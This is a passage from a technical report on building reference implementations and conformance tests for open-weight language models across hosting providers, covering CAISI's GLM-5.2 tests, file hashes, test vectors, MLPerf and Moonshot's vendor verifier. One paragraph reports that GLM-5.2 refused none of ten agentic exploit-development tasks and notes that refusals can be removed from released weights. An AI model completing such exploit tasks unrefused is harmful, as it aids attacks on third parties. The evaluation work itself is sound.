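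For mathematics, Z.ai recommends a prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. With it, the model scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems, and came third of the five models in CAISI's results. If the other models' scores had stayed the same, a 5% drop would have put it last.

CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's own results on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 to rule out configuration errors and confirm that FP8 had not reduced accuracy much. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, recommends a similar check. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warns that evaluators who host a model themselves are particularly at risk of accidentally degrading it through quantization, engine bugs or a wrong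 template.

The two tests CAISI reproduced consist of self-contained questions, but its later cyber and software tests require the model to use tools over many steps. A parser fault like the one in vLLM could lower the scores on these agent tests without affecting the scores on the two reproduced tests. Reproducing one of the developer's agent results would have been a stronger check but harder to do. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

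CAISI also warned that tests run through an API might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". A host can add its own filters. CAISI added none, so its safeguard results describe what someone running the weights privately would encounter. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits as an agent. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested the model only with prompts and users can also remove the refusals from the weights.

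CAISI switched off the external filters on the American models to measure their maximum capability, but left every model's trained refusals in place. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's result on ExploitBench, the exploit development test, because the model didn't refuse. Its score of 21.4% on all 41 tasks could still understate the highest capability anyone could obtain from it, because CAISI allowed 300 messages per task and used the weights as released. A determined attacker could use more messages and modify the weights.

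Evaluators can't always choose their measurand. When the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 that same month, Moonshot had not yet published the weights. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's "hosting setup" limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider uncertainty than for the other models. (This assessment also gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, slightly more than CAISI's earlier figure.)

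### What self-hosting requires

Many evaluators would struggle to copy CAISI's set-up. Wu and colleagues cite Moonshot's deployment guide for Kimi K2, which lists 16 H200 or H20 GPUs as the minimum for serving the FP8 weights with a context window of 128,000 tokens. Evaluators would also have to repeat the work often as new models come out. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, only two months after GLM-5.2.

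In February 2026, NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for CAISI. The notice was market research and offered no contract, but its requirements indicate what the job involves. A supplier would have to serve new models within a few business days of release and handle sudden increases in use without CAISI reserving all the capacity in advance. It could not keep any of the data. It would also need a checklist for testing that it served each model correctly, including reasoning and tool calls.

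Two weeks later, NIST revised the notice and added three requirements: security controls, direct access to GPUs, and a way to prompt models without a chat template. The last would let CAISI build its own prompts, which is how the vLLM contributor traced the main fault with Kimi K2. With direct access to GPUs, CAISI could also run its own inference engine or modify the weights.

An evaluator with a smaller budget who rents machines can still set all five fields of the served claim. One who buys access to a model that someone else runs depends on the host's settings and checks. That may be good enough for evaluating a named service, but it is a weak basis for a reference implementation.

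### Standardised or tuned settings

Z.ai's mathematics prompt shows why using the same settings for every model may be unfair. A common prompt may suit one model and lower another's score by several points. But an evaluator who spends a week improving one model's prompt and an hour on another's will partly measure the difference in effort.

The International Network separates scoring from generation. Evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria, with the same graders. How far they should standardise the prompts and decoding settings depends on what they want to learn.

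For a comparison between hosts, the settings should be identical, because the evaluation is testing the host. Tuning the prompt to each host could hide the fault the evaluator is looking for. For a comparison between models in their developers' configurations, each model should get its own developer's recommended settings. The agent software and budget can still be the same for all models. CAISI did this, using the same basic agent for its agent tests, apart from a version tuned to match the official ExploitBench, and setting token budgets by test. A common agent isn't neutral, because the choice of scaffold affects some models more than others, but readers at least know which agent and budget each model had.

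An evaluator who wants to measure the highest obtainable capability has to tune each model as far as the budget allows. This tuning can overfit, meaning that the evaluator finds a prompt that happens to suit the test questions but does no better on new ones. The Network therefore recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

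On small tests, this would leave few questions for the final score. GPQA-Diamond would have 40 to 59 of its 198 questions left, and ExploitBench only 8 to 12 of its 41 tasks. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. For a test as small as ExploitBench, an evaluator would probably do better to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep all 41 for the final score.

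### The objection that nobody uses the reference version

A customer who buys GLM-5.3 through an API gets one of the many versions that hosts sell, not the evaluator's private deployment. A score for that deployment may therefore describe a version no customer has used. The Network advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as is practical, which gives this objection some support.

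The usual reply is that a fixed point lets evaluators describe the setups people do use. Few workshops are at exactly 20 °C, yet parts from different factories fit together because engineers specify their lengths at that temperature. If a model scores 80% on one host and 70% on another, the scores alone don't show whether the second host has a fault or the first has added something helpful. A reference score of 80% would suggest that the second host is responsible for the difference. Evaluators who tested different hosts, or the same host months apart, can also compare their results if they all ran the same reference.

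This reply works only if someone tests the hosts, because an evaluator can't calculate a host's score from the reference value the way a machinist can calculate a rod's length at 23 °C from its length at 20 °C. The gap may also depend on the task, since a host can match the reference on mathematics and fall well short of it on tool calling. The objection applies to anyone who publishes a reference value as the performance customers can expect.

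This objection is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a person planning an attack can run the weights privately and may prefer to. It is largely right for a company that buys from a single host. Such a company should test the host's service directly, and it needs a reference mainly to find out why a score is disappointing. The designer of a reference can also narrow the gap by choosing a configuration close to common use, as CAISI did when it picked FP8.

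## Writing the reference implementation

Once an evaluator has chosen a configuration, they have to describe it exactly enough that a stranger could rebuild it and confirm that the copy works. The description is a manifest, which lists every file, program and setting. To check the copy, the stranger also needs what cryptographers call test vectors, which are known inputs published with the outputs a correct copy should give.

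### Identifying the files

A model's name is not enough to identify it, because the owner of an online repository can replace the files without changing the name. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested files from the library of the inference engine Ollama, and one of them was republished there before the study ended.

A cryptographic hash solves this problem. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. The manifest should give a separate hash for the weights, the tokenizer, the chat template and the file of default settings. If the developer later corrects the template, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, readers can see that the weights stayed the same.

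Matching hashes show that two people have the same file, but not who made it. To show that too, the developer can sign the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation publishes a standard format for signing models this way.

Two files can also contain identical weights but have different hashes, because a file may store a licence, a name or default settings alongside the weights. Patodiya found one quantized version of Microsoft's phi3.5 in four places under different names. Patodiya identified two of the copies by their file hashes, but found the third only by comparing the weights directly. Anyone who used that third copy as an independent check would have been comparing the same weights with themselves. A careful manifest therefore includes one hash of the whole file and another of the weights alone.

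### Running the file before trusting it

A correct hash doesn't mean that the model works. Patodiya tested 305 versions of code-writing models from the Ollama library, nearly all of them quantized, on 15 easy programming tasks. If a version solved two or fewer but a higher-precision version of the same model did well, Patodiya ran the low-scoring version on all 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a standard test. Seven versions failed. Six solved no tasks, and the seventh solved six.

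These versions produced text at normal speed without crashing or showing an error, and some of the text looked reasonable at first. When asked for a one-line function that measures the length of a string, one model wrote a fluent introduction, the function's opening line and a description of what the function did, but left out its body.

Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights, and every number matched. The files were exactly what their makers had intended, so they would all have passed a hash check. They performed badly because the makers had quantized them without calibration, which means running the model on sample text to find the weights that matter most. Without that information, rounding to two or three bits per number does a lot of damage. With calibration, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113 at three of its four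 failing precision levels. At the fourth it never solved more than 30.

The same uncalibrated method did not break the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, so an evaluator can't tell from the method alone whether a file will work. All seven failures were low-precision versions of models with at most four billion parameters. An evaluator who runs a large model in FP8 is unlikely to encounter this fault.

A missing template could affect a model of any size. Two community versions of deepseek-coder-6.7B came without one, so Ollama used a generic format. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101.

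The 15-task check takes about 30 seconds on one consumer GPU, so there is little reason to skip it, but it detects only near-total failure. The two-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed by solving 13 of the 15 tasks, but it solved only 10 of 49 other tasks, compared with 28 for a four-bit version.

### The manifest

The software should be specified as carefully as the model files. A container packages a program with the libraries it depends on, and has its own hash. Pape and colleagues ran all their engines in one container with fixed versions. The driver that controls the GPU is usually outside the container, so the manifest has to list it separately. The manifest should also name the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, because an engine may use different ones on different machines.

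The table shows a short manifest for gpt-oss-120b. The hashes and version numbers are invented, and a real manifest would be a file that software can read.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | gpt-oss-120b reference, version 1.0 |
| Weights | OpenAI's release, SHA-256 5e1f… |
| Tokenizer | SHA-256 a902… |
| Chat template | SHA-256 07bd… |
| Precision | MXFP4 as released, with no further quantization |
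| Engine | vLLM, container SHA-256 c44a… |
| Kernels | Attention kernel named, automatic selection off |
| Hardware and driver | Two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, driver 580.95 |
| Batching | Up to 32 requests at once, batch-invariant mode off |
| Decoding | Temperature 1.0, no repetition penalty |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Length limits | 131,072 tokens of context, 32,768 per reply |
| Parsers | Reasoning parser and tool parser, both named |
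| Filters | None |
| Test software | Inspect, version and settings listed |

Each setting needs an explicit value, even when it matches the default, because an engine's defaults can change with the next release.

The test software belongs in the manifest because it can alter requests too. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, marks tool definitions as "strict" for many hosts unless the evaluator switches this off. Inspect can also replace a model's chat template, but when it connects to a vLLM server that is already running, the evaluator has to set the template on the server.

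If an evaluator gives Inspect two vLLM servers with the same model name in a single run, Inspect sends every request to the first address. An evaluator comparing two copies of one model would then test one server twice and might conclude that the two agree.

### Test vectors

Someone who follows the manifest can still make a mistake, and test vectors help them find it. The kind that takes the least compute is a set of conversations with the exact token IDs the model should receive. It should include awkward cases, such as a conversation with tools, or one in which an earlier tool call has an empty text field. Either case might have exposed a fault that the vLLM contributor found in Kimi K2's prompts. The IDs have to match exactly, and checking them takes no GPU time.

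The comparison should use the tokens that reach the model, because an engine may alter a finished prompt, as Ollama did when it added an extra start token. Inspect can send token IDs instead of text, which avoids converting them to text and back. UK AISI says some servers may still add their own special tokens, though vLLM doesn't.

Next come log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to tokens. The evaluator feeds a fixed text to the reference and to the copy, and records the log-probability that each one gives to every token in it. Since the text is fixed, one changed token can't send the rest of an answer in a new direction, as it can when the model writes freely. If the reference gives the values a₁ to aₙ and the copy gives b₁ to bₙ, one measure of the difference is the root mean square error:

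RMSE = √( ((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²) / n )

An RMSE of 0.1 means the probabilities typically differ by about 10%, because e^0.1 is about 1.1. In most of Pape and colleagues' comparisons, the engines stayed within 0.01 of the reference until their answers diverged. A copy that uses the same engine and hardware as the reference should stay at least as close, so a larger difference deserves an explanation.

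Log-probabilities would also have exposed the broken files in the Ollama library. Patodiya measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability. A perplexity of 11.5 means that the model was about as uncertain as if choosing among 11.5 equally likely tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had a perplexity of 11.5 at 16 bits, 12.1 at four bits and 66,391 in the broken two-bit version. But perplexity doesn't reliably predict a model's score. One calibrated three-bit version had about six times the perplexity of the 16-bit version and still solved 76 of the 164 programming tasks.

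The last and most expensive test vector is a full set of benchmark results. For every question and every run, the evaluator publishes whether the answer was correct, how long it was and why the model stopped. A total score alone can hide many problems, including faults in the scoring. Patodiya's scoring software at first marked one task as failed for all 305 versions, because the task's tests were slow and could run out of time when many ran at once. When Patodiya rescored the answers one at a time, 275 versions passed. A table of individual results makes it easy to spot a task that every model fails, which is almost impossible to detect from a total score.

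| Test vector | How closely it should match | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs for set conversations | Exactly | Wrong template or tokenizer, extra start token | Anything that happens after the prompt |
| Log-probabilities for fixed text | Within a small tolerance | Wrong weights, quantization, faulty kernels | Decoding settings, parsers, length limits |
| Scores with results for each question | Within the variation between runs | Any fault that changes many answers | Small faults, and faults in untested tasks |

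If an evaluator publishes full answers, developers may train later models on them, which would spoil the test, and answers from a dangerous-capability evaluation could help an attacker. Where either risk applies, the evaluator can publish a pass or fail for each numbered question and share the answers privately.

### Full precision or the developer's precision

If a developer publishes several versions of a model, the one it serves to its own users is usually a better reference than the most precise one, even though rounding adds error. CAISI made this choice for GLM-5.2. Evaluators can then run the higher-precision version once to measure how much accuracy the lower precision loses. Some models have no higher-precision release. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights already in MXFP4, so a 16-bit copy would contain the same rounded numbers, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in FP8.

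Evaluators who quantize the weights themselves should record the software version, the method and the calibration text. Otherwise readers may blame the precision for a fault in the method. Patodiya cites an earlier study that scored a two-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 0% on a code-completion test and attributed this to the precision. Patodiya's calibrated two-bit versions solved about two-thirds of HumanEval+, although the two studies may not have used the same file.

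Patodiya made a similar mistake in the first version of the study by comparing the failing files with another distributor's calibrated ones and concluding that the conversions were defective. Only a rebuild with the same method showed that the conversions were not defective.

### The developer's API or self-hosted weights

The developer's own API is an obvious candidate for the reference. The developer knows how the model should run, and the API may include components that nobody else has, such as Moonshot's Enforcer. Using the API also costs far less than renting a rack of GPUs.

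But an evaluator can't compute a hash of an API. The developer may change the engine without notice or withdraw the model, and then nobody could repeat the measurement. A self-hosted copy is therefore the better reference, and the API is useful for checking it. If the evaluator can't resolve a difference between the two, the manifest should list it as a known deviation. For Kimi K2, the entry might read "the developer's API blocks calls to unavailable tools, and this reference does not".

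### Deterministic or production mode

In batch-invariant mode, the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. Thinking Machines measured how much this slows inference by running Qwen3-8B on one GPU and requesting 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM. The model was small and the answers were short, so the slowdown could be quite different for a large reasoning model.

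The extra time is worthwhile for test vectors. If a deterministic reference gives a different answer from last month's, the evaluator knows that the cause is a change in the system rather than chance. Pape and colleagues ask engine developers to provide a deterministic mode for debugging and validation.

The case for deterministic inference is weaker when producing the reference value. A deterministic answer is no more accurate than any other. If two tokens are nearly tied, the engine outputs the same one every time, so a lucky or unlucky result becomes a permanent part of the score. Hosts run in production mode, so the reference value should come from many runs in that mode and be published with the variation between runs. Pape and colleagues suggest that leaderboards test models on both a reference implementation and a fast engine where they can, and publish the difference.

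### One reference or one for each type of hardware

Exact agreement is possible on identical hardware. Patodiya repeated part of the study on a second machine with the same type of GPU and the same software, and all 225 answers matched character for character. When Patodiya moved five of the broken files from an NVIDIA GPU to an Apple one, the files still failed every task but produced different text.

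Changing the hardware seems to matter less than changing the engine. Pape and colleagues found a gap between engines of up to 17.2 points on a different NVIDIA GPU, close to the 16.6 points on the original GPU. This supports a single reference value for all hardware, with separate log-probabilities for each type of chip. The token IDs should be the same everywhere.

Some hosts can't run the reference container. Groq and Cerebras, for example, design their own chips, and software built for NVIDIA GPUs won't run on them. An evaluator can compare these hosts only by their behavior.

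### Lessons from MLPerf

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has for years used reference implementations in MLPerf Inference, its set of speed tests for AI hardware and software. A company could make a model faster by making it less accurate, so the rules tie the results to a reference model.

Companies that want like-for-like comparisons enter the closed division, where their model must be equivalent to the reference. Dell Technologies, describing an earlier round, says entrants may calibrate the model for quantization but not retrain it. They must also reach an accuracy target, which EEWorld says is usually 99% of the reference model's accuracy, or 99.9% for high-accuracy versions of a test. For DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons set the target at 99% of the FP8 reference's accuracy. It supplies that reference for vLLM, SGLang and PyTorch so that the model can run on more kinds of chip.

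MLCommons (2026) added gpt-oss-120b in version 6.0, with these targets at high reasoning effort:

| Test | Runs per question | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 3 | 84.68% |

The AIME target is 199 correct answers out of 240. MLCommons measures speed separately, on summaries of medical articles at low reasoning effort. An entrant could run an accurate configuration for the accuracy test and a faster, less accurate one for the speed test. To prevent this, MLCommons also checks GPQA-Diamond accuracy in the configuration used for speed, and requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10% of the reference implementation's.

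The length check is easy to run and worth copying. It would have detected the DeepSeek model's shortened answers on GPQA-Diamond when run on Ollama. The second accuracy check is also a useful precedent, because a host, too, might treat test questions differently from ordinary requests.

The targets themselves are less suitable for evaluators. MLPerf sets a minimum, which makes sense for a speed test, and entrants can reach it in different ways. AMD, for example, used 4-bit weights for Llama 2 70B in the same version. An evaluator also needs to know when a host scores well above the reference, as Amazon Bedrock does with gpt-oss-120b, because that host may be running something different. None of the three gpt-oss-120b tests would reveal a broken tool parser.

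### Lessons from certified reference materials

The sample a hospital uses to check its glucose machine, such as frozen blood serum, can be a certified reference material. ISO 17034 is the international standard for organisations that produce these materials. A certified material must be homogeneous and stable, and its certificate must state its assigned value, the uncertainty of that value and its traceability.

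Homogeneity means that every bottle in a batch is alike. A serum producer has to test bottles from across the batch, and some variation always remains. Copies of a file are identical, which can be checked in seconds by comparing hashes, but the running system is not homogeneous because the same file can give different text on different hardware. An issuer should therefore install the reference on several machines and measure how much the scores differ.

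Stability means that the value doesn't drift during the material's stated lifetime. Serum deteriorates, even in a freezer. Model weights don't deteriorate, but the hardware and software used to run them change. GPUs go out of production, new drivers drop support for old GPUs, and a container may depend on a download that disappears.

The scoring can change as well. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) corrected the answers to two questions in its long-document test and updated the language model that grades the replies. Raw scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. A reference value therefore needs a version number, and the issuer should rerun the test vectors on a schedule to check whether the value still holds.

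The idea of an assigned value carries over well to model evaluations. The issuer runs the test many times and publishes the average with its uncertainty. More runs reduce that uncertainty, up to a point. When Artificial Analysis went from 10 to 25 runs per question on its long-document test, the average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The value applies only to the test that produced it, so a certificate for GPQA-Diamond gives no information about tool calling.

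Traceability carries over least from metrology to model evaluation. A hospital's glucose reading is traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons, with a known uncertainty at every step, connects it to a recognised reference, usually the international units of mass and amount of substance. No such unit exists for skill at science questions, so a model's score can be traceable only to the reference implementation and its written procedure. Metrology allows this, and engineers already accept it for the Rockwell hardness of steel, which is defined by the procedure that measures it. A different but equally reasonable procedure would give different numbers, so evaluators have to agree on one.

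### Who should issue the reference

The developer is best placed to write the first version because it knows which template and settings it intended and can publish them on the day of release, when hosts make the most mistakes. But it also benefits from a high score, so it shouldn't be the only one to set the reference value.

Artificial Analysis already acts as an independent issuer. It compared 103 hosted versions of models with its own deployments and found that 24 scored statistically below them. But it covers only six open-weight models, and it dropped GLM-5.2 less than five months after the model's release. That is reasonable for a company helping customers choose a host today, but an evaluator may need an old reference years later to check a disputed result.

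MLCommons has more experience than anyone in maintaining reference implementations that competitors accept. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to describe a score as unverified if MLCommons hasn't reviewed it. Its new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, comes closer to the problem of comparing hosts because it is designed around separate test software that can send requests to any API. According to NVIDIA (2026), results for the benchmark's first full version came out in November 2026. The benchmark mainly measures speed, although MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* also promises quality targets.

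MLPerf's slow pace is a problem for evaluators. MLCommons plans to publish results about every six months (*MLPerf Inference*), but Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after two months. The September 2026 round still included Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023 (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). Old models are fine for comparing chips, but a government assessing a new model's cyber capabilities can't wait for the next round.

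It makes sense for the developer to publish the manifest and the first test vectors with the weights, and for an independent body to then rebuild the reference, assign the values and keep an archive. For dangerous capabilities, that body should probably be a public institute, since it can hold sensitive test results and doesn't sell access to models. NIST is an obvious candidate in the United States, because it already produces certified reference materials and CAISI is part of it. Other countries may not want to depend on an American institute for values that affect their security, so at least two institutes should rebuild each reference and publish any disagreement.

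## Testing whether a host performs the reference's functions

An evaluator with only API access to a host can still run the same tasks on the host and the reference implementation and compare the results. This is called a conformance test, and it checks whether the host behaves as the reference does within a stated tolerance. Each task uses only some parts of the served configuration, so the choice of tasks determines which faults the test can find.

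### Moonshot's six checks

The most developed public example is Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* ("vendor" is Moonshot's word for a host), which compares each host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API. Moonshot published the 4,000-request test in 2025, after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls on other companies' services. The vLLM contributor later used this test for debugging.

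Tool calls were only part of the problem. When Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the model, users reported odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced many of them to wrong decoding settings. It then found large, widespread gaps between its own API and other hosts that were harder to explain. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a broader suite released with Kimi K2.6. The table lists the suite's six checks and the scores Moonshot's API achieved.

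| Check | Task | Faults it should expose | Moonshot's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with various settings | Host does not enforce the rules for temperature and other settings | Every test must pass |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | Broken image handling | 91.0% |
| MMMU Pro Vision | University-level questions with images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8% |
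| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics, averaged over 32 runs | Cache bugs and damage from quantization | 98.4% |
| K2VV ToolCall | Conversations with tools on offer | Missing, unnecessary or malformed tool calls | Serves as the baseline |
| SWE-Bench | Programming as an agent | Faults that appear over many steps | Not given |

Running the tests in this order saves money, because a host has to pass pre-verification before any benchmark runs, and OCRBench takes only five minutes. AIME allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens, so it can reveal faults in the cache where an engine keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. Such a fault may do no visible harm until the answer gets long.

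The full suite took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours. Outsiders can't repeat all of it, because Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench check, which depends on a separate sandbox for running code.

DigitalOcean, a cloud company, reported in July 2026 that its first run of the verifier on its version of Kimi K3 produced 30 failures, 26 of them from one missing feature. Kimi K3 lets a customer add tools partway through a conversation by attaching them to a system message. DigitalOcean's software passed these tools along without processing them, and the engine ignored them. The customer got a success code, but the model could not use the new tools. After DigitalOcean added the feature and fixed several smaller faults, all of Moonshot's tests passed.

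Conforming to a developer's rules doesn't always help an evaluator, as one of the smaller faults shows. DigitalOcean had rejected any temperature other than 1.0, because Kimi K3 always samples at 1.0. Moonshot required hosts to accept any value from 0 to 1, even though the value has no effect. A host that passes this check will therefore accept a requested temperature of zero and sample at 1.0 without warning the evaluator.

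### Scoring tool calls

Moonshot scores tool calls in two ways. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the reference. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's calls that fit the schema, which describes the arguments each tool accepts.

For trigger similarity, a request counts as a true positive (TP) if both the host and the reference call a tool, a false positive (FP) if only the host does, and a false negative (FN) if only the reference does. The score, known in statistics as F1, is

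F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a host has 600 true positives, 40 false positives and 60 false negatives. Its trigger similarity is 1,200 / 1,300, or 0.923. If a parser fault removes half of the 600 matching calls, the host has 300 true positives, 40 false positives and 360 false negatives, and its similarity drops to 600 / 1,000, or 0.60. Schema accuracy is still 100% if the 340 remaining calls are all well formed.

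The table shows a selection of Moonshot's results by host from 15 November 2025, which include a real case. For hosts that passed the trigger-similarity limit, Moonshot published only that they had passed.

| Host or engine | K2 Thinking, trigger similarity | K2 Thinking, schema accuracy | K2-0905, trigger similarity | K2-0905, schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 73% or more | 100% | 80% or more | 100% |
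| SiliconFlow | 73% or more | 99.0% | 80% or more | 99.8% |
| DeepInfra | 73% or more | 86.9% | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM | 73% or more | 87.2% | 80% or more | 76.0% |
| Together AI | 73% or more | 84.6% | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Novita | 72.2% | 96.5% | 80% or more | 100% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80% or more | 96.7% |
| Groq | not listed | not listed | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | not listed | not listed | 50.6% | 84.5% |

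All 1,042 of Groq's calls fitted their schemas, so an application that checked only whether calls were valid would have found nothing wrong, but Groq's trigger similarity was only 69.5%. Moonshot's API made 1,274 calls on the same requests. These figures imply that Groq matched about 805 of those calls, missed about 469 and made about 237 that the API did not make.

vLLM had the opposite problem. It reached a trigger similarity of 83.6% after the template fixes, but its schema accuracy was low because it lacked Moonshot's Enforcer. Five other entries for K2-0905, including Together AI, had schema accuracy between 71% and 74%, so they probably lacked a similar component.

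F1 gives no credit for correctly not calling a tool. Moonshot's API called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests for K2 Thinking, so a broken host that called one every time would score 3,916 / 5,958, or about 66%. Chutes called a tool on 3,657 requests and scored 68.1%, hardly better. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of tool calls next to the F1 score.

### Setting the pass limit

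The reference won't get a perfect score against itself, because sampling is random and many requests can be handled either by searching the web or by answering directly. When Moonshot ran its own API repeatedly against its baseline, trigger similarity averaged 0.76 for K2 Thinking and 0.84 for K2-0905. The invented host's 0.923 is higher than both averages, but it would be a warning sign if the reference usually scored 0.97 on its own repeats.

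The lowest scores in Moonshot's repeats were 75.8% and 82.7%. Moonshot set its pass limits slightly lower, at 73% and 80%, but gives no formula for them. EvalScope reuses the 73% figure in its own version of the test, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, and calls it a rough threshold.

An evaluator can set a limit that others can check by running the reference n times, calculating the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores, and using

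limit = m − t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and sets how often a faultless host will fail. The square root accounts for estimating the mean from only n runs. If ten runs have a mean of 0.840 and a standard deviation of 0.006, and the evaluator accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, t is 2.82 and the limit is 0.822.

The runs should cover several machines and different loads, or the limit will be too strict for a busy host. Testing many hosts also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 14 faultless hosts has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 13%, so the evaluator should retest a failing host before publishing its name.

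### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A limit of this kind identifies hosts that differ from the reference by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't show that the others are equivalent. With few questions or runs, even a badly degraded host may not differ significantly from the reference. Artificial Analysis found 24 of 103 hosted versions statistically below its own deployments, but this doesn't establish that the other 79 were as good.

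To show equivalence, the evaluator first has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for their purpose. Someone who wants to distinguish models five points apart might accept hosts within three points of the reference.

The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure. The evaluator tests whether the data rule out that the host is worse than the reference by the margin or more, and separately whether they rule out that it is better by the margin or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can call the host equivalent within that margin. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies inside the margin.

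The table applies a margin of three points to three invented hosts. The usual test finds a difference if the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Host | Difference from reference | Standard uncertainty | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 3.0 | −7.9 to 3.9 | −6.9 to 2.9 | No | Not shown |
| B | −1.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 to −0.3 | −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
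| C | −6.0 | 1.0 | −8.0 to −4.0 | −7.6 to −4.4 | Yes | No |

Host A would pass an ordinary significance test only because the evaluator collected too little data. Host B would fail it even though its shortfall, while real, is too small to matter. An evaluator who relied on significance alone would therefore favor hosts that were tested less thoroughly.

The evaluator can also use the procedure to plan how much testing to do. A host identical to the reference has at least a 90% chance of passing with a three-point margin only if the standard uncertainty of the difference is about 0.9 points or less. If that uncertainty is 3.0 points with one run on each side, and all of it comes from chance variation between runs, the evaluator needs about 11 runs on each side.

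Trigger similarity needs only one of the two tests, because a host that agrees with the reference more often than the reference agrees with itself is no cause for concern. An ordinary benchmark needs both, because a score well above the reference's is also suspicious.

Evaluators have to fix the margin before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they could choose four points because a favoured host came out at 3.5.

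### OpenAI's tests and OpenRouter's Exacto

With gpt-oss, OpenAI published a guide to verifying implementations of the model and a set of tests that anyone can run on their own deployment. In *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac*, Willison ran the AIME 2025 test on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which took about three and a half hours on a laptop. Willison first had to raise the default context limit of LM Studio, the program that ran the model. This approach gives users a score but doesn't select hosts, so users have to decide whether the score is good enough.

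OpenRouter has changed how it selects hosts. In October 2025, Clark's *Provider Variance* introduced Exacto, a service that sent requests for five models only to hand-picked hosts. A host had to be among the best at producing valid tool calls, call tools about as often as other hosts did, and not be blocked by many customers.

Customers had to ask for Exacto by name, and its lists went out of date. In March 2026, OpenRouter replaced it with an automatic version that applies to every request with tools unless the customer opts out. According to *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), the new version reassesses hosts about every five minutes by speed, valid tool calls and benchmark scores, and moves outliers to the back of the queue. Hosts with too little data go in the middle. Oliva reports that tool-call errors for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 fell from about 8% to about 1%. DeepSeek V3.2's score on a simulated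 airline-service test rose from 69% to 74%.

An agent test sent through OpenRouter may therefore reach different hosts than a test that uses no tools. An evaluator can avoid this by naming a single host in each request.

The benchmark rule in OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation compares hosts with one another. The baseline for each model is the median of the hosts' scores during roughly the first 21 days of testing, and a host loses its place if its current score is more than two standard deviations below that baseline. This requires no reference implementation, so OpenRouter can apply it to many models. But if most hosts run an engine with the same bug, the median reflects the bug, and the rule doesn't reward a host that has fixed it. Oliva notes that hosts vary most just after a model's release. If testing starts then, a low baseline and a wide spread may make the threshold too lenient.

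OpenRouter's tool-call error rate also doesn't account for missing calls. It is the share of replies ending in a tool call that contain at least one invalid call. In the vLLM contributor's first test of Kimi K2, 30 of 248 calls were invalid, so this measure would have given an error rate of 12%. About a thousand other calls were missing and would not have counted. The original Exacto's check on how often a host called tools could have caught the missing calls, and the airline test might catch them now.

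### Objections

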